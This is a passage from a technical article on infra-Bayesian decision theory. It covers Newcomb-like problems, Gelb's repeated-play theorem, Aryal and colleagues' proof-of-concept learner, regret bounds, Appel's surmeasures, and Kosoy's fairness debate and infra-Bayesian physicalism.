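Let ζ_i be the prior weight of hypothesis Θ_i. The value of a policy under the prior is the weighted average of its values under the hypotheses, up to a rescaling that is the same for every policy. The policy that is best for the prior therefore has the smallest possible weighted sum of regrets. If some family of policies learns the collection, its weighted sum of regrets tends to 0, so the smallest sum does too. No regret is negative, so the best policy's regret on Θ_i is at most its weighted sum divided by ζ_i, and therefore also tends to 0.

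So the designer doesn't have to tell the agent how to explore, because the best policy for the prior already explores as much as is worthwhile. But the proposition doesn't specify which collections are learnable, how long learning takes, or how to compute the policy.

### What ordinary learners settle on

Kosoy's comparison is with classical reinforcement learning. One common kind of learner, called *value-based*, keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how such learners behave when the environment may react to their policy.

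Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if no other action would give more reward than the actions it takes, when the world's response to the policy is held fixed.

Suppose Omega knows how often the agent one-boxes but cannot foresee each individual choice. If the agent one-boxes 99% of the time, Omega fills Box B 99% of the time. One-boxing brings $990,000 on average, and two-boxing, which the agent occasionally tries, brings $991,000. The agent concludes that two-boxing is better and does it more, so Omega fills the box less often. Two-boxing still brings $1,000 more than one-boxing, however often Omega fills the box. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to two-box, and an agent that converges ends up with about $1,000 a round.

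If Omega instead foresees each individual choice, including experiments, one-boxing is always followed by $1 million and two-boxing by $1,000, so the learner comes to one-box. Kosoy's concession that classical learners succeed in repeated Newcomb's problem is true for this Omega but not for the other.

A value-based learner does badly in counterfactual mugging even if Omega predicts perfectly. After heads, paying always loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The $10,000 comes after tails, in a different episode, where the learner makes no choice and so has no action to credit. It learns to refuse and averages $0 an episode instead of $4,950. This supports Kosoy's other claim, that classical learners do not in general reach the optimal reward in repeated Newcomb-like games.

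Some learners never settle on any policy. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that in some cases a learner normally cannot converge to it. Death in Damascus without a coin for sale illustrates the difficulty. If Death goes to each city as often as the agent does, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, because favouring one city makes the other safer.

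These results concern learners that score actions, but a learner could score whole policies instead. In transparent Newcomb, it could follow each of the four policies π(i,j) for a hundred episodes and then keep using the one with the lowest average loss. Omega would predict it correctly in every episode, so the learner would find the best policy in both versions, including the full-box-dependent version with a perfect predictor, where the infra-Bayesian encoding fails. The same method works for counterfactual mugging. So success in a small repeated game does not show that an agent needs infra-Bayesian hypotheses. But the method is useless for larger problems such as the ten-step one described earlier, which has 2^1023 policies, too many to try one at a time.

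### Gelb's theorem on repeated play

Gelb's theorem relates the agent's worst case in the supra-POMDP encoding, where Murphy makes a new prediction for each episode, to its real loss against Omega. Let L* be the lowest expected loss per episode that any policy achieves against the real Omega, and let L_k be the loss in episode k. The score for a whole run is the discounted average

L_γ = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^k L_k, over k = 0, 1, 2, …

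The theorem applies if the problem is pseudocausal, so that every harmful misprediction has some chance of being exposed. It has two parts:

- As γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case value of L_γ in the encoding approaches L*.
- If a family of policies has a worst-case loss that approaches this lowest value, its real loss against Omega approaches L* too.

The second part is the one a learning agent needs. It means that if the agent does well by its own pessimistic standard, it also does well in the actual game.

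The second part of the theorem follows easily from the first. Murphy can always choose to predict correctly, so a policy's worst-case loss is at least its real loss, which is at least L*. If the worst-case loss approaches L*, the real loss must also approach L*.

For the first part, let the agent play in every episode the optimal policy π* that the definition of pseudocausality provides. Pseudocausality guarantees that a prediction with no risk of contradiction leads to a loss of at most L*. Murphy therefore loses some probability whenever he makes a prediction that pushes the loss above L*. There are finitely many possible predictions, so there is a number s < 1 such that every harmful misprediction reduces the probability to at most a fraction s of what it was.

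Suppose Murphy makes m harmful mispredictions over the whole run. Gelb bounds the expected loss in two ways. At most s^m of the probability is left, and no loss is greater than 1, so the expected loss is at most s^m. It is also no greater than it would be if the m bad episodes came first, where discounting reduces them least, and each had a loss of 1. For a run without end, the two bounds together are

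expected loss ≤ min( s^m, 1 − γ^m + γ^m L* ).

If Murphy mispredicts only a few times, the second bound is close to L*, because a few episodes carry little weight when γ is near 1. If Murphy mispredicts many times, the first bound is close to 0. Either way, Murphy cannot keep the expected loss much above L*.

Gelb's proof leaves the final limit to the reader, and there is a detail to take care of. Murphy can decide whether to mispredict as the run goes on, so m may differ from one history to another. But the histories with at least m harmful mispredictions have a total probability of at most s^m. For every m, the expected loss is therefore at most

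L* + (1 − γ^m) + s^m.

Choosing a large m makes the last term small, and then choosing γ close enough to 1 makes the middle term small, so the theorem holds.

The theorem covers Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who errs 1% of the time, because that problem is pseudocausal. But it assumes that every episode starts afresh, whatever happened in the previous one, and a real hitchhiker who dies in the first episode has no second one in which to expose the driver's mistake.

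The theorem also assumes that the agent's hypothesis is the encoding of the problem it actually faces, so by itself it isn't a result about learning. Proposition 12 supplies the missing step if the encodings of several problems form a learnable collection. The agent's regret on the true problem's encoding then tends to 0, and the second part of Gelb's theorem converts this into nearly optimal play against Omega. (Appel proved the proposition for the 2020 kind of hypothesis and Gelb uses contributions, but the argument about weighted regrets is the same for both.)

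A simple strategy shows that a finite list of pseudocausal problems is learnable. Suppose the problems share their actions, observations, horizon and losses, and differ only in how Omega behaves. The agent starts with the problem that has the lowest L* and plays its π*. If its average loss stays clearly above that L*, it moves to the problem with the next lowest L*, and so on. Until it reaches the true problem, its average loss outside short trial periods is at most slightly above that problem's L*. Once it reaches the true problem, Murphy can keep the average loss above L* only by mispredicting repeatedly, and a long run of mispredictions has almost no probability. The strategy is practical only for short lists, because with a long list the trial periods alone could take longer than any real agent has.

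### Transparent Newcomb with an Omega that sometimes errs

Gelb's noisy version of full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb shows how many episodes may be needed for the theorem. Suppose that, with probability ε = 0.01, Omega fills Box B even for an agent that would take both boxes. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to a payoff of $1,001,000, about 0.001 to $1 million, about 0.999 to $1,000, and 1 to $0.

Suppose the agent follows policy π(2,1), taking both boxes if Box B is empty and one if it is full. Murphy's most harmful prediction is π(2,2). With probability 0.99, Box B is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes for a loss of 0.999. With probability 0.01, Box B is full, and the agent takes one box. This contradicts the prediction, so the branch disappears. The worst-case loss is 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989.

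An agent whose policy really is π(2,2) also has a worst-case loss of 0.989. It finds an empty box just as often, and when the box is full it leaves with $1,001,000, a loss of 0. A branch with a loss of 0 counts the same as a branch that has disappeared. So the two policies tie in a single episode, although their real losses are 0.001 and 0.989.

The tie breaks in the second episode. If Murphy treats the π(2,1) agent as a π(2,2) agent twice, only runs in which Box B is empty both times keep their probability. That probability is 0.99² = 0.9801, and the mean loss is about 0.979. The π(2,2) agent never contradicts the prediction, so it loses no probability and its mean loss is still 0.989.

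Over n episodes, Murphy can mispredict the π(2,1) agent m times and predict it correctly in the rest. The expected mean loss is

0.99^m × [0.999m + 0.001(n − m)] / n,

and Murphy picks the m that makes this largest. Fixing m in advance costs Murphy nothing here, because the agent has only one possible surviving history once Murphy has chosen which episodes to mispredict.

| Episodes | Murphy's best number of mispredictions | Worst case for π(2,1) | Worst case for π(2,2) |
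| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

In short runs Murphy mispredicts every time. In longer runs this would leave almost no probability, so Murphy stops after around a hundred mispredictions, which is 1/ε. At 100,000 episodes even one misprediction would reduce the expected loss more than it adds to it, so Murphy makes none and the worst case equals the real loss.

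In the middle of this range, the worst-case loss is roughly 1/(e × ε × n), where e is about 2.718. The number of episodes needed to reach a given loss therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε. If Omega erred once in a million episodes, the agent would need about ten million episodes to reduce its worst-case loss to 0.037. If Omega never erred, the factor 0.99 would become 1, and no number of episodes would help.

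The agent ranks π(2,1) above π(2,2) from the second episode on, but it overestimates the loss of π(2,1) for much longer, which can lead to a bad decision. Suppose it could also walk away from every episode with a guaranteed loss of 0.5, and had to choose one course for the whole run. It would walk away from any run shorter than 69 episodes, although π(2,1) has a real loss of only 0.001.

If the reward for Nirvana is infinite, the agent doesn't need the problem to repeat. The 1% chance of exposure would be enough to deter Murphy, and the worst case in a single episode would be 0.001.

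The agent doesn't learn anything in this example. It already knows the game, and every number in the table is for a plan it made in advance. Repetition helps because the missing probability accumulates over the run, so Murphy can make fewer wrong predictions per episode.

### The first implementation

In a paper accepted by a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Aryal and colleagues present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Their agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of a-measures, which Appel also uses for updating. Each a-measure pairs a set of weights with a constant. A hypothesis is generally an infinite set of a-measures, but the agent keeps only the set's corner points because only they can determine the worst case. The designer can combine hypotheses by averaging them with prior weights, as a Bayesian would,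 or by putting them into one set and letting Murphy choose.

At each step the agent calculates the worst-case value of each policy in a grid of candidates and picks the best. It then draws an action from that policy and updates on what it observes. The candidate policies may be random, although Appel's theory allows only deterministic ones.

The test on Newcomb's problem uses small sums: Box A always holds $1, and Box B holds $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor has an accuracy a between 0.5 and 1. The predictor reads p, not the individual choice, and predicts one-boxing with probability

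q = p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

Taking Box B brings $10 whenever the prediction was one-boxing, and two-boxing always adds $1. The expected reward is therefore

10q + (1 − p) = (11 − 10a) + p(20a − 11).

The expected reward rises with p if a is above 0.55 and falls with p if a is below it, so the best policy is always to one-box above that accuracy and always to two-box below it. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing brings $10 and two-boxing $1. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected rewards are $9 and $2. Aryal and colleagues ran the agent at different accuracies, averaging over 1,000 episodes, and it chose the optimal policy throughout. They report that the approach is also optimal in Death in Damascus, in an asymmetric version of it, and in a coordination game.

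A value-based learner would do badly against this predictor. Two-boxing pays $1 more for every value of q, so Bell and colleagues' theorem implies that the learner can settle only on two-boxing, however accurate the predictor is. Aryal and colleagues, though, compare their agent in this game with the calculated optimum, not with a classical learner. They argue informally that a CDT agent would two-box, but grant that an EDT agent would also one-box.

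Their Newcomb test gives the agent nothing to learn and leaves out most of what is distinctive about the theory. The agent calculates its belief directly from each candidate policy, so Murphy has no predictions to choose from, and the test doesn't involve Nirvana, missing probability or pseudocausality.

The implementation handles only *stateless* problems, in which the agent observes nothing relevant between the start of an episode and its choice, so a policy is just the number p. Because no observation rules out a branch before the choice, an updateless agent acts just like one that reconsiders its plan. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent chooses after seeing the coin land heads, and it pays only if its update preserves the value of the tails branch. The agent also chooses after an observation in XOR blackmail, where it has received the letter, and in transparent Newcomb.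 A test of updateless behaviour would need an agent that plans over at least two steps, which Aryal and colleagues leave to future work.

The other experiments have no predictor. In four ordinary two-armed bandits (games in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two levers with unknown chances of a reward), the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same beliefs, which is a check that the code is right.

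In another bandit, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the levers' chances of paying at each step. The first lever's probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, even if the first keeps paying more, because the second's worst case is 0.4 rather than 0.3. It beats Bayesian agents that are certain of a particular pair of probabilities. But as Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second lever.

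The agent learns under this kind of uncertainty only in the last experiment. One lever gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, pulling the better lever also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent lets Murphy choose whether the world is risky, but has ordinary prior probabilities for which lever is better. The table gives the median total regret at the end of a run for Bayesian agents that usually pull the lever with the highest expected reward.

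| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian agent's prior for "risky" | Bayesian regret | Infra-Bayesian regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the danger, but no better than one that is right about it. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to about a hundred times as much regret. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true world, a stricter standard than Appel's, which is the best guaranteed result. They acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so the bounds don't show that average regret per step falls to zero.

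### Regret bounds without efficient algorithms

The theory of how fast an infra-Bayesian agent can learn has advanced most for problems without predictors. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) deals with bandits in which each lever has a set of possible reward distributions instead of a single one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this to a much wider class of problems. In every round, the agent makes a decision and receives an observation. A hypothesis assigns to each decision a convex set of probability distributions over observations. Nature may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice may change from round to round and depend on what the agent has done before.

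For a hypothesis M and a run of T rounds, Appel and Kosoy define regret as

T × (the best reward per round that M guarantees) − (the agent's expected total reward),

taken in the environment, among those consistent with M, where this is largest. They compare the agent with a guarantee and not with the best decision in hindsight, which is the usual standard when nature is hostile. An earlier result that they cite explains the choice: in some problems with several steps per episode, regret measured in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

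A class of hypotheses is called learnable if regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1, because the average regret per round then tends to zero. Learnability depends largely on a version of the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much reward an agent must give up when the hypotheses it cannot yet tell apart have different optimal decisions. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the agent's estimates improve, and the agent can obtain accurate estimates, the class is learnable. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can learn the class.

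The algorithm keeps an estimate of what each decision leads to and drops hypotheses that have been too far from the estimates. It then chooses a decision at random, with probabilities that balance immediate reward against information about the remaining hypotheses.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the hypothesis. If the odds conflicted with a true hypothesis for long, its bettor would win more money than the market contains, which is impossible, so the odds must become consistent with the hypothesis. Another bettor wins when rewards are lower than the market's estimates, which keeps the estimates from being too optimistic.

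For a class of bandits with linear structure, which Kosoy's earlier work covers, the regret grows roughly as √T. Appel and Kosoy reduce its dependence on the number of dimensions Z of the hypothesis space from Z² to Z. They also treat robust Markov decision processes, in which nature chooses each transition between states from a set. For S states, A actions, and T episodes of H steps each, their bound is

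H × √(S³ × A × T),

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With the old bound, cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth takes a thousand times as many episodes, and with the new one it takes a hundred times as many.

The bound for Markov decision processes doesn't cover Gelb's encoding of a predictor because it assumes the agent can see the current state. In the encoding, the state includes Murphy's predicted policy, which the agent never sees. The sets in Appel and Kosoy's framework also contain only full probability distributions, so a contradiction cannot remove probability as it does in Gelb's.

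Their general framework can also include Newcombian problems in another way, though the applications they suggest are household robots, self-driving cars and investment. A "decision" can be a whole policy for one episode, and the "observation" can be the completed history. A hypothesis about Omega then specifies the distribution over histories that each policy would produce. This is a more systematic version of the learner that tries whole policies in turn. Murphy doesn't have to mimic a predictor, so the approach doesn't require pseudocausality, but the agent has to treat every policy as a separate option.

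Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Even for Markov decision processes with visible states, they leave open whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order √T with computation polynomial in H, S and A. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies computation in bandits, which have no changing state for the agent to track. None of these works provides an efficient algorithm for problems with hidden states, and Gelb's encoding turns every Newcombian problem into a problem of this kind.

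## When a wrong prediction can never be exposed: repairs and the dispute over fairness

In full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, Murphy can keep Box B empty, so an agent that would take only Box B if it saw the box full never gets to show it. Appel knew of this failure in 2020 and described ways around it. Kosoy later questioned whether an agent should succeed in such a problem.

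### Exploration

Suppose a coin sometimes reverses what the agent does. The agent always knows what it intended, even when it does the opposite. Omega predicts the agent's intentions and also foresees how the coin will land, so when the coin will reverse the agent's act, Omega reverses its decision about the box. The agent now goes to Nirvana if its intention, rather than its act, contradicts the prediction.

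Suppose the coin reverses the agent's act 1% of the time, and Murphy predicts π(2,2) for an agent whose policy is π(2,1). In 99% of plays, Omega expects the agent to take both boxes if Box B is full, so it leaves Box B empty. The agent intends to take both, as predicted, and gets $1,000. In the other 1%, Omega expects the coin to turn an intention to take both into taking one, so it fills Box B. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one. The coin reverses this choice, but the agent's intention has already contradicted the prediction, so the agent goes to Nirvana.

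Any other wrong prediction carries the same risk. Whatever Murphy predicts, Omega fills the box for one result of the coin flip and leaves it empty for the other, so the agent has at least a 1% chance of meeting each situation. If Nirvana has infinite reward, Murphy has to predict correctly. Appel gives no figures for this version, but the usual payoffs give the following.

| Intended policy | No reversal (99%) | Reversal (1%) | Expected payoff |
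| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π(1,1) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| π(1,2) | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| π(2,1) | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| π(2,2) | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |

The agent therefore plans to take only Box B if it finds that box full. π(1,1) yields $10 more than π(2,1) because a reversal leaves the agent with an empty Box B, and the agent then takes both boxes by accident.

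Random behaviour wouldn't be enough if Omega ignored the coin, because a prediction of π(2,2) would then leave the box empty in every play and the agent would never see a full one. The repair also replaces the original problem with a slightly different one, in which the chance of exposing a wrong prediction is small but not zero. With a finite penalty, the agent would again need many episodes to benefit from the repair, as it does with a predictor that sometimes errs.

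### Infinitesimal chances

In another repair, which Appel found more interesting, the agent always carries out the action it chooses, but Omega errs with some probability ε. The agent knows only that ε is above 0 and at most 0.01. If Nirvana has infinite reward, the encoding works for every such ε, and one might hope to recover the case of a perfect predictor by letting ε shrink to 0.

In the earlier example, Murphy predicts that an agent with policy π(2,1) will always take both boxes. For any positive ε, the agent has some chance of finding a full box, taking it alone and going to Nirvana, so its expected reward is infinite. When ε is 0, it gets $1,000. Appel's definitions require a hypothesis to be a closed set, meaning one that contains the limits of its members. The hypothesis must therefore include the environment with ε = 0, which Murphy picks.

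Appel also tried adding the limits later, after converting the environments into a belief function and keeping only the outcomes without Nirvana. For π(2,1), the remaining distributions give a full box with probability 1 − ε and an empty one with probability ε, since Appel's Omega errs in both directions. In the limit the box is certainly full, which is correct. But the resulting belief function still isn't pseudocausal, so no set of ordinary environments produces it. Murphy had reached the bad outcome through a series of environments that all offered a chance of infinite reward, and only the limit lacked that chance.

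A *surmeasure* is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. A history with positive probability must be labelled "possible", but one with zero probability may have either label. Appel writes the probability of a zero-probability history labelled "possible" as 0⁺, an infinitesimal amount. Murphy avoids every surmeasure in which Nirvana is possible.

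Appel then changes what it means for two measures to be close. Normally, a measure that gives Nirvana a probability of one in a billion is very close to one that gives it none. In Appel's *surmetric*, the distance between two measures is the larger of two numbers. One is the ordinary distance. The other is γ^t, where γ is a fixed number below 1 and t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under one measure and impossible under the other. (If the labels all agree, this number is 0.)

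Suppose γ is 0.9 and the relevant history has length 2. However small the error rate ε becomes, the outcome with that error rate stays at least 0.81 away from the unlabelled outcome with no errors. Its distance from the labelled version, in which the full box has probability 0⁺, shrinks to 0 as ε does. The outcomes therefore converge to the labelled version, where the agent's expected reward is still infinite, so Murphy gains nothing by going to the limit.

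Theorem 1 of Appel's work on belief functions shows that adding a limit to the ordinary measures for every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another in the surmetric gives exactly the space of surmeasures.

The repair depends on infinite reward. If Nirvana is worth 1, or if a contradiction only removes probability as in Gelb's version, an infinitesimal chance of either makes no difference to the expected loss. Repetition doesn't help, because the chance that an event with probability 0⁺ ever occurs remains infinitesimal over any finite number of episodes.

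### What the translation theorem adds

One can also give the agent the acausal belief function itself instead of a set of environments, and it then earns the million.

Theorem 3.2, the acausal translation theorem, connects this approach with surmeasures. Appel calls a causal hypothesis *surcausal* if it is built from surmeasures, meaning that it comes from a set of environments that may contain 0⁺ chances. By the theorem, adding labelled Nirvana outcomes turns any acausal hypothesis into a surcausal one, and removing everything in which Nirvana is possible recovers the original. The same removal turns any surcausal hypothesis into an acausal one.

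In transparent Newcomb, the acausal hypothesis lists a single outcome for π(2,1): the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. The translation adds other outcomes, including one where Murphy mistakes the agent for π(2,2), the box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Pseudocausality also requires this outcome, and there it lowered the agent's worst case. In the translation, the outcome is labelled to show that a full box, followed by Nirvana, was possible, so Murphy won't choose it.

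A surcausal hypothesis may change when it is converted to the other form and back, but the change cannot affect what the agent chooses. Appel also proves that two hypotheses give the same worst case for every policy and every utility function exactly when their Nirvana-free parts are the same. The world can therefore be described as a set of environments even when it contains a perfect predictor, but this requires probabilities that no experiment could measure.

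### Kosoy's argument from learning

The critical reader cited transparent Newcomb as evidence that the Nirvana trick only returns what the modeller puts in. Kosoy replied that she was leaning towards the view that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal, though she called this debatable.

Her argument starts from the premise that, in such a problem, the agent must follow the best policy even after an observation that is impossible under its own assumptions. For example, an agent that believes in a perfect Omega and plans to take both boxes is certain that it will never see Box B full.

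She then requires a learner to discard any hypothesis that completely rules out something it has observed, and to act on its remaining hypotheses. Otherwise, evidence could never correct the learner. But the reason for leaving the $1,000 behind came from the hypothesis about Omega. Once the agent discards that hypothesis, it no longer has that reason, and a different choice may be better under the remaining hypotheses. Kosoy concludes that an agent can be "too updateless".

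A numerical example shows why she treats zero differently from a very small probability. Suppose a Bayesian agent gives 99% to a perfect Omega and 1% to the hypothesis that a fair coin toss decides whether Box B is filled. It plans to take both boxes in every case, and then it sees a full box. A perfect Omega would never have filled the box for this agent, so the agent becomes certain of the coin toss. Under that hypothesis, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent sticks to its plan. Now suppose that Omega wrongly fills the box 1% of the time. The weights after the observation are 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for Omega and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the coin toss. The agent still gives Omega a probability of about two thirds, so that hypothesis still affects its choice.

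The argument is weakest where it requires a learner to discard the hypothesis, because Appel's own update rule doesn't require that here. The rule multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by P, the amount of utility at stake after the observation. For the acausal version of a perfect Omega, P is 1 after the agent sees a full box, since an agent that would take one box gets the million and an agent that would take both gets almost nothing. For the coin toss, P is 0.5. The weight on Omega therefore rises from 99% to about 99.5%, whereas the Bayesian's fell to zero.

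The agent can still learn that there is no Omega, at least in this small case, even though it keeps the Omega hypothesis after seeing a full box. Suppose it plans to take only Box B when the box is full, but then finds the box empty. Under the hypothesis of a perfect Omega, the box would certainly have been full, and nothing the agent does with an empty box can affect its utility. P is therefore 0, and the agent discards the hypothesis.

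Kosoy's argument also depends on which agent considers an observation impossible. An agent that already follows π(2,1) sees a full box every time, just as it expects. In the empty-box-dependent version, by contrast, the best policy is π(1,2), which earns the money because of what the agent would do if the box were empty, though it never sees an empty box. If it did see one, Kosoy's requirement would have it discard the Omega hypothesis and probably take both boxes. Omega would foresee this and leave the box empty. Yet this problem is pseudocausal in Gelb's sense, while the full-box-dependent one isn't. Kosoy's argument singles out the right problem only from the standpoint of an agent that hasn't yet found the best policy and so expects never to see the full box.

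### What makes a problem fair

Kosoy drew a conclusion about which problems are fair tests of a decision theory, a question she took from Eliezer Yudkowsky's original paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky considered an agent that chooses whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. This agent does well on some problems, such as one in which Omega pays only those who choose alphabetically. Its success there doesn't show that everyone else is irrational, so a theorist who judges agents by their winnings needs a criterion for which problems count.

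A natural criterion is that the payoffs may depend on what the agent would do, but not on how it decides. This excludes the alphabetical problem, because an agent that takes the same option for a different reason gets nothing. It allows both versions of transparent Newcomb. Kosoy proposed adding pseudocausality to the criterion, arguing that agents cannot learn to do well without it. She left open whether the right condition might be weaker than pseudocausality but stronger than the one that updateless decision theory assumes.

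The reader had "higher expectations from learning agents" and thought they should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy conjectured in reply that there was "probably a literal impossibility theorem lurking there", but didn't say what the theorem would state. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later work on which Kosoy gave feedback, doesn't settle the matter. Gelb's theorem makes pseudocausality a sufficient condition for the encoding to work, which leaves open what other kinds of learner can do. According to Gelb, a learner that relies on the encoding in the perfect full-box-dependent problem learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy. Its regret can be low whether it would take one box or both on seeing a full one.

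An impossibility theorem would need to exclude the simple learner that tries whole policies in turn, since that learner learns to earn the million from a perfect Omega. Kosoy remarked that one could easily build such an algorithm from Exp3, a standard method for bandits whose rewards an adversary may control, but that this reduces the problem to blind trial and error over policies. She wants a learner that exploits regularities in the world, including regularities in how predictors behave. Any theorem of the kind she has in mind must therefore concern learners that use hypotheses efficiently, because a test of learnability alone would not class the full-box-dependent problem as unfair.

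Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the theory of agents, takes a position closer to the reader's. By Kosoy's account, he sees a tension between Bayesian updating and *reflective consistency*, which roughly means that an agent doesn't want to replace its own way of making decisions. He would give up Bayesian updating to keep reflective consistency. Kosoy agreed about the tension and thought agents should give up part of Bayesian updating, as they do in counterfactual mugging. But she was willing to sacrifice reflective consistency in problems that aren't pseudocausal, because she considers learnability more important there.

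The sacrifice can be expensive. An agent that knows it faces a perfect Omega, and that it will take both boxes if Box B is full, can expect $1,000. It would gain by paying anything up to $999,000 for a device that forced it to take only Box B when it is full, provided Omega took the device into account. Garrabrant's side can count this willingness to pay against the agent's decision procedure. Kosoy's side can reply that the agent would want the device only if it knew for certain which problem it faced, and that learning agents never know this for certain.

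### An agent that looks for itself in the universe

Kosoy had said she came to her view through work on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a variant of the theory. After her spouse Marcus pointed out that she had mischaracterised it, she added a correction saying that pseudocausality isn't quite the right fairness condition for a physicalist agent, which would take one box in a straightforward repeated version of full-box-dependent transparent Newcomb.

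*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) drops the division of the world into an agent and an environment. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and about what every program would output. The agent knows its own source code and works out where the universe is running that code and on what inputs. In a second interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained that a universe counts as running a program when the physical world looks different depending on what the program outputs. So if Omega simulates the agent and fills a box according to the result, the universe is running the agent inside Omega.

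To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its own program follows the policy, then calculates the worst-case loss. The most obvious approach, which is also the updateless one, is to suppose this for every possible history. Kosoy and Appel reject this approach as not "fair" because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that somebody has started with false memories. An agent that has to choose on behalf of such copies cannot treat its memories as evidence, so it cannot learn.

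Under their own definition, the agent is responsible for its action after a history h only if two conditions hold:

- At every earlier point in h, the universe really ran the agent, and the agent really chose the action that h records.
- The history is consistent with the agent's computer having given correct results.

Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain. Kosoy said neither would, since the agent's inputs resume where they left off. The chain does break if somebody runs the agent on a memory of doing something it wouldn't do.

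The first condition concerns only the earlier points in the history, which probably explains why the agent succeeds in transparent Newcomb, although Kosoy didn't derive the result. When the agent sees Box B, all its earlier choices are real. It is therefore responsible for what it would do on seeing a full box, even if the actual box is empty and only Omega's simulation sees a full one. The simulation runs the agent's own program, so Murphy has no separate prediction to get wrong. If the agent's policy is to take one box, the simulated agent does so and Omega fills Box B.

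Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative. Their one result in its favour was that the agent's evaluation of a policy doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes for histories that contradict it, and they hadn't proved any bounds on the agent's loss. Physicalism also restricts what an agent can want, because running more programs must never make things worse by the agent's standards. The agent therefore can't prefer that a program full of suffering not be run, which Kosoy considers the strongest objection to the theory.

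### Two buttons and a green light

Kosoy gave two examples in which a physicalist agent may still depart from updateless choice. In the first, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills Box B if and only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The agent isn't allowed to randomise.

| After the button it presses | After the other button | Payoff |
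| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $0 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

An updateless agent chooses the whole policy at once and takes one box in both cases. If a physicalist agent intends to press A, it isn't responsible for what its program does in a history where it remembers pressing B, because it wouldn't make that choice. Kosoy says the agent regards the one that pressed B as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable. Murphy can assume that this other agent takes both boxes, which leaves Box B empty. Taking one box is then worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes both. It loses $999,000 because it can't count on its own behaviour after pressing a button it didn't intend to press.

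An agent that uses Gelb's encoding does no better in this example. Murphy can predict that it would take both boxes after pressing B, and an agent that presses A can never show that this prediction is wrong.

In the second example, the agent sees a red or green light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills Box B if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. But the light is always red. An updateless agent plans to take one box after green and both boxes after red. Omega therefore fills Box B, and the agent sees red, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000.

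The physicalist agent may take both boxes whatever the colour, and so find Box B empty and get $1,000. Kosoy explains that if the agent remembered a green light, it would decide that all its assumptions about the world needed revising. It would then have no reason to act on those assumptions. Her argument about impossible observations is strongest here because a green light is impossible under every policy, whereas in transparent Newcomb a full box is impossible only for agents that would take both boxes.

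Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, the buttons in this second example seem to determine whether the agent is responsible for what happens after the green light, even though they look superfluous. Without them, the green light would be the last thing the agent saw before choosing, like the full box in transparent Newcomb. All its earlier choices would be real, and it would be responsible for what it did after green. With the buttons, Omega can start a simulation that already remembers seeing green and pressing A, without ever having run the agent through the choice of button. The memory of that choice is then false, so the agent isn't responsible for what the simulation does.

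## Comparison with functional, updateless and evidential decision theory

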